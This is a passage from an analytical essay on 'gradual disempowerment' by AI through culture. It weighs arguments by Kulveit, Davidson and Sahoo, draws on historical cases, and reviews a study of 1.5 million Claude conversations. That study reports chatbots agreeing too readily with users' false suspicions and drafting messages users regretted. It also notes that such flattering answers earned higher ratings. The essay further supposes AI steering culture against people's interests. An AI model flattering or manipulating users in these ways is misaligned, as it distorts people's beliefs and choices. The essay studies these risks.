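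The comparison describes the outcome better than the cause. Governments and settlers took Indigenous land and suppressed Indigenous customs by force. Canada, for example, banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast of the Pacific Northwest, from 1885 to 1951. People who drift towards AI entertainment would not face such coercion, and they might find it easier to turn back. But they might have less reason to try, because nobody would have visibly taken anything from them.

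In absolute disempowerment, people no longer benefit from culture either. Culture might change too quickly for them to understand, or AI systems might use extremely compelling media to direct human effort towards goals that don't benefit people. At the extreme, culture would operate mainly for and between AI systems. This scenario requires much stronger assumptions than relative disempowerment, because AI systems would need the resources to sustain a culture that people neither wanted nor paid for. Even Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, depended on people who ran the agents and often prompted them.

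### Culture, the economy and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture, the economy and the state as three connected systems. Culture affects the state through the beliefs of voters and politicians. It affects the economy through what people buy and which jobs they respect, so a new stigma against an industry can make it hard for companies to recruit. The economy and the state also affect culture. Companies buy advertising and media outlets, and most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that have invested heavily in AI. Governments decide what schools teach and which kinds of expression are legal.

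These connections can protect people or harm them. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Attempts to protect culture can also backfire, because a government that restricted harmful AI media would gain power over what citizens see. If AI had made that government less dependent on citizens' work and taxes, citizens would have less power to resist.

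*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further and calls culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral". In this account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, which leads to weak regulation, more AI and an even more distorted culture. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI displaces people from producing, choosing, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves them and they can't recognize what has happened. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops counting, but if AI changes what they value, they may just feel that they want different things.

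That is a good reason to think cultural disempowerment would be hard to notice, but it does not show that the process starts in culture. The evidence for that claim is one short passage stating that recommendation algorithms have radicalized politics, shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions. Its only citation is a 2014 essay by Tarleton Gillespie on the public role of algorithms, which did not measure any of these effects. The experiment on X found a shift in opinions but did not measure any effect on laws or company decisions. The process could just as easily begin in the economy, for example when a studio adopts AI to save money.

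To show that culture comes first, researchers would have to find cases in which AI changed people's values and the new values then led to weaker rules or more use of AI. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence that could help to track such changes:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The first three terms measure how far people, rather than AI, make popular works, choose what others see, and talk and create with one another. The fourth compares the diversity of AI culture with that of human culture. Citizens' assemblies would help set the weights, which add up to 1.

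The index is a better measure of who does the work than of whose wishes prevail. Someone who tells an AI feed what to show would lower the selection score as much as someone whose feed ignores their requests. The definition of memetic capture is also hard to test, because people who complain about AI culture have recognized the problem and so are not fully captured, while those who don't complain may be captured or just content.

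### Do human attention and money still select?

Somebody has to pay for the AI accounts in the example of the harsh sect. Tom Davidson's main criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is based on this point. He argues that even if AI produces most culture, people will decide which culture is profitable as long as they own most of the wealth. People harmed by AI media would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. AI systems whose own culture made them bad for people would lose customers. Davidson doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he agrees that anti-human ideas could spread more easily once economies no longer needed human workers.

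Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but that culture largely forms them. If AI produced most culture, he argued, it could influence what people want to buy. He pointed to anonymous political accounts on X, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, which he believes influence even Elon Musk. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that made culture, and that ideas that seriously reduced their believers' influence would still tend to lose out.

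A commenter on Davidson's post offered another reason for optimism. The French court read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges, partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI could make good writing so easy to produce that people who wanted to keep human control could make work as engaging as their opponents', even with 1 percent of the resources. Audiences could then choose a side on its merits, or at least according to their existing preferences. But this would only work if people saw both sides, and a recommendation system might show them only one.

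Currently, people's attention and money select which culture succeeds, as the weak demand for AI songs shows. But recommenders can change what people pay attention to, partly by influencing whom they follow. Demand therefore limits AI-run culture, but it depends on supply more than Davidson's argument allows.

His reply also does little for people without much money. He expects AI to concentrate wealth. If a few thousand owners controlled culture, humans would still be in charge of it, but most people would have lost their say.

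### Did harmful cultures really die out?

Kulveit's main historical example is a prophecy from southern Africa. In 1856, during an epidemic of cattle disease, a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse said that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today, and Kulveit concludes that belief in it ended because it destroyed the community that held it.

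But the Xhosa survived, and a reader of the essay pointed out that they now number more than nine million. A simpler explanation is that the survivors stopped believing the prophecy because the ancestors did not return. In that case they learned from a disaster, and competition between groups had little to do with it.

Such competition happens, but slowly. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate that about 2 to 31 percent of groups disappeared each generation. They calculated that at such rates a practice that helped groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through this competition.

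Harmful practices can also survive attempts to ban them. The Manchus, who did not practise foot-binding, conquered China in the seventeenth century and tried to ban it, but it lasted into the twentieth. Campaigners then persuaded families to promise that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. *Cultural Evolution and its Discontents*, a book on culture as a parasite, argues that ideologies routinely exploit people for their own survival and that people seldom notice.

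*Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that harmful customs can last, especially if they also bring some benefit. Its premise is convincing only for extreme cases. A belief that persuaded all its followers to die at once would not last long. A peaceful belief can also fade if it leaves too few followers, as happened with the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and now has only a handful.

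Most harmful customs were probably checked more by people noticing the harm and changing their minds than by whole communities collapsing. The loss of human hosts is therefore less alarming in itself, but any influence of AI on people's judgement matters more.

### By what standard is a culture misaligned?

*Gradual Disempowerment* defines a system as aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. For culture this definition is partly circular, because culture affects what people want. The paper acknowledges this problem in a footnote, which notes that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. It argues that researchers can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare.

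If most people in a town fifty years from now preferred AI companions to marriage, many of us would say, judging by today's preferences, that something had gone wrong. But people who judged by the preferences of their own time would also have condemned many changes that people now value, such as marriage between people of different religions. If we judged by the townspeople's preferences instead, we would see nothing wrong, but we would also have to approve of any culture in which people learned to like it. Kulveit expects disempowerment to feel fine from the inside, because people would have learned from their culture why it was good.

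Measuring welfare avoids part of this problem. If the townspeople were lonelier, sicker or more afraid than their grandparents, their approval would be less reassuring. However, people disagree about what makes a life good, and someone living pleasantly in a virtual world might score well on a questionnaire.

Another test is how people came by their preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster (1983) described adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes are sour. If the townspeople had plenty of chances to meet one another, knew what the companions' makers gained and could criticize them publicly, their choice would deserve more respect than if they had never known an alternative. This test is not perfect either, since children never choose their first culture. But it can distinguish persuasion that people can examine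 and reject from influence they can't see, and it doesn't require everyone to agree on how to live.

The same difficulty affects the practical question of whether people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears. Davidson thinks they can, with the help of truthful AI advisers. This works only if people still regard the change as a problem and want to hear the truth about it. But Davidson also sketches a more worrying scenario, in which people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks.

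### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in real use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, using software that let them study patterns without reading the chats.

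They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really hers, or acts against her own values. Suppose she wants to protect a forest from developers. A chatbot could mislead her about which animals live there, pressure her into thinking jobs should always come first, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

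A conversation rarely reveals someone's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. One language model screened out irrelevant chats, and another rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted following the chatbot's advice.

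| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software. The chatbot was more likely to agree too readily with users' suspicions, for example that relatives or government agents were spying on them, than to invent facts, which it seldom did. Some people sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

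In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when people had acted on the advice and regretted it. The high ratings support Davidson's worry about flattery, since a company that trained a chatbot on them could reward it for misleading people. But in a test with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such responses.

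In the rated conversations, potential for harm also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It rose within the riskiest topics too, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the trend. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharp rise, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the models, a change in who gave ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot.

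The rates are rough estimates. More than 95 percent of the software's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale one level can separate mild from moderate. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted the advice later. They also had no comparison with human advice. Friends can also encourage a false suspicion or dictate a bad message, and without knowing how often they do, one can't say whether Claude made people's judgement worse overall.

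### From conversations to a whole culture

Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between single conversations and the larger argument. They write that people who work with AI will compete with people who don't before AI systems compete with people on their own. If the people who work with AI are faster but their output reflects their values less well, culture could drift away from those values even though people take part in all of it. This is a hypothesis, and the study did not track what users published or taught others.

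Rates of severe cases could also miss the kind of influence that matters most for a culture. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether to go to a cousin's wedding, and its usual advice to protect their time persuades 2 in 100 to stay at home. The weddings would have 20,000 fewer guests, although none of the conversations looked alarming. At the rate in the study, about 760 in a million conversations would have severe potential for false beliefs. Those could be terrible for the people involved and still change the culture less, because the beliefs might have little in common. One user might come to believe he was a prophet, and another that her neighbours were spies.

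To detect a cultural change, researchers would have to follow groups of people with and without a chatbot for years and measure whether their habits and values moved in the same direction and spread to people who didn't use it. They would also have to check whether people who disliked the change could still reverse it.
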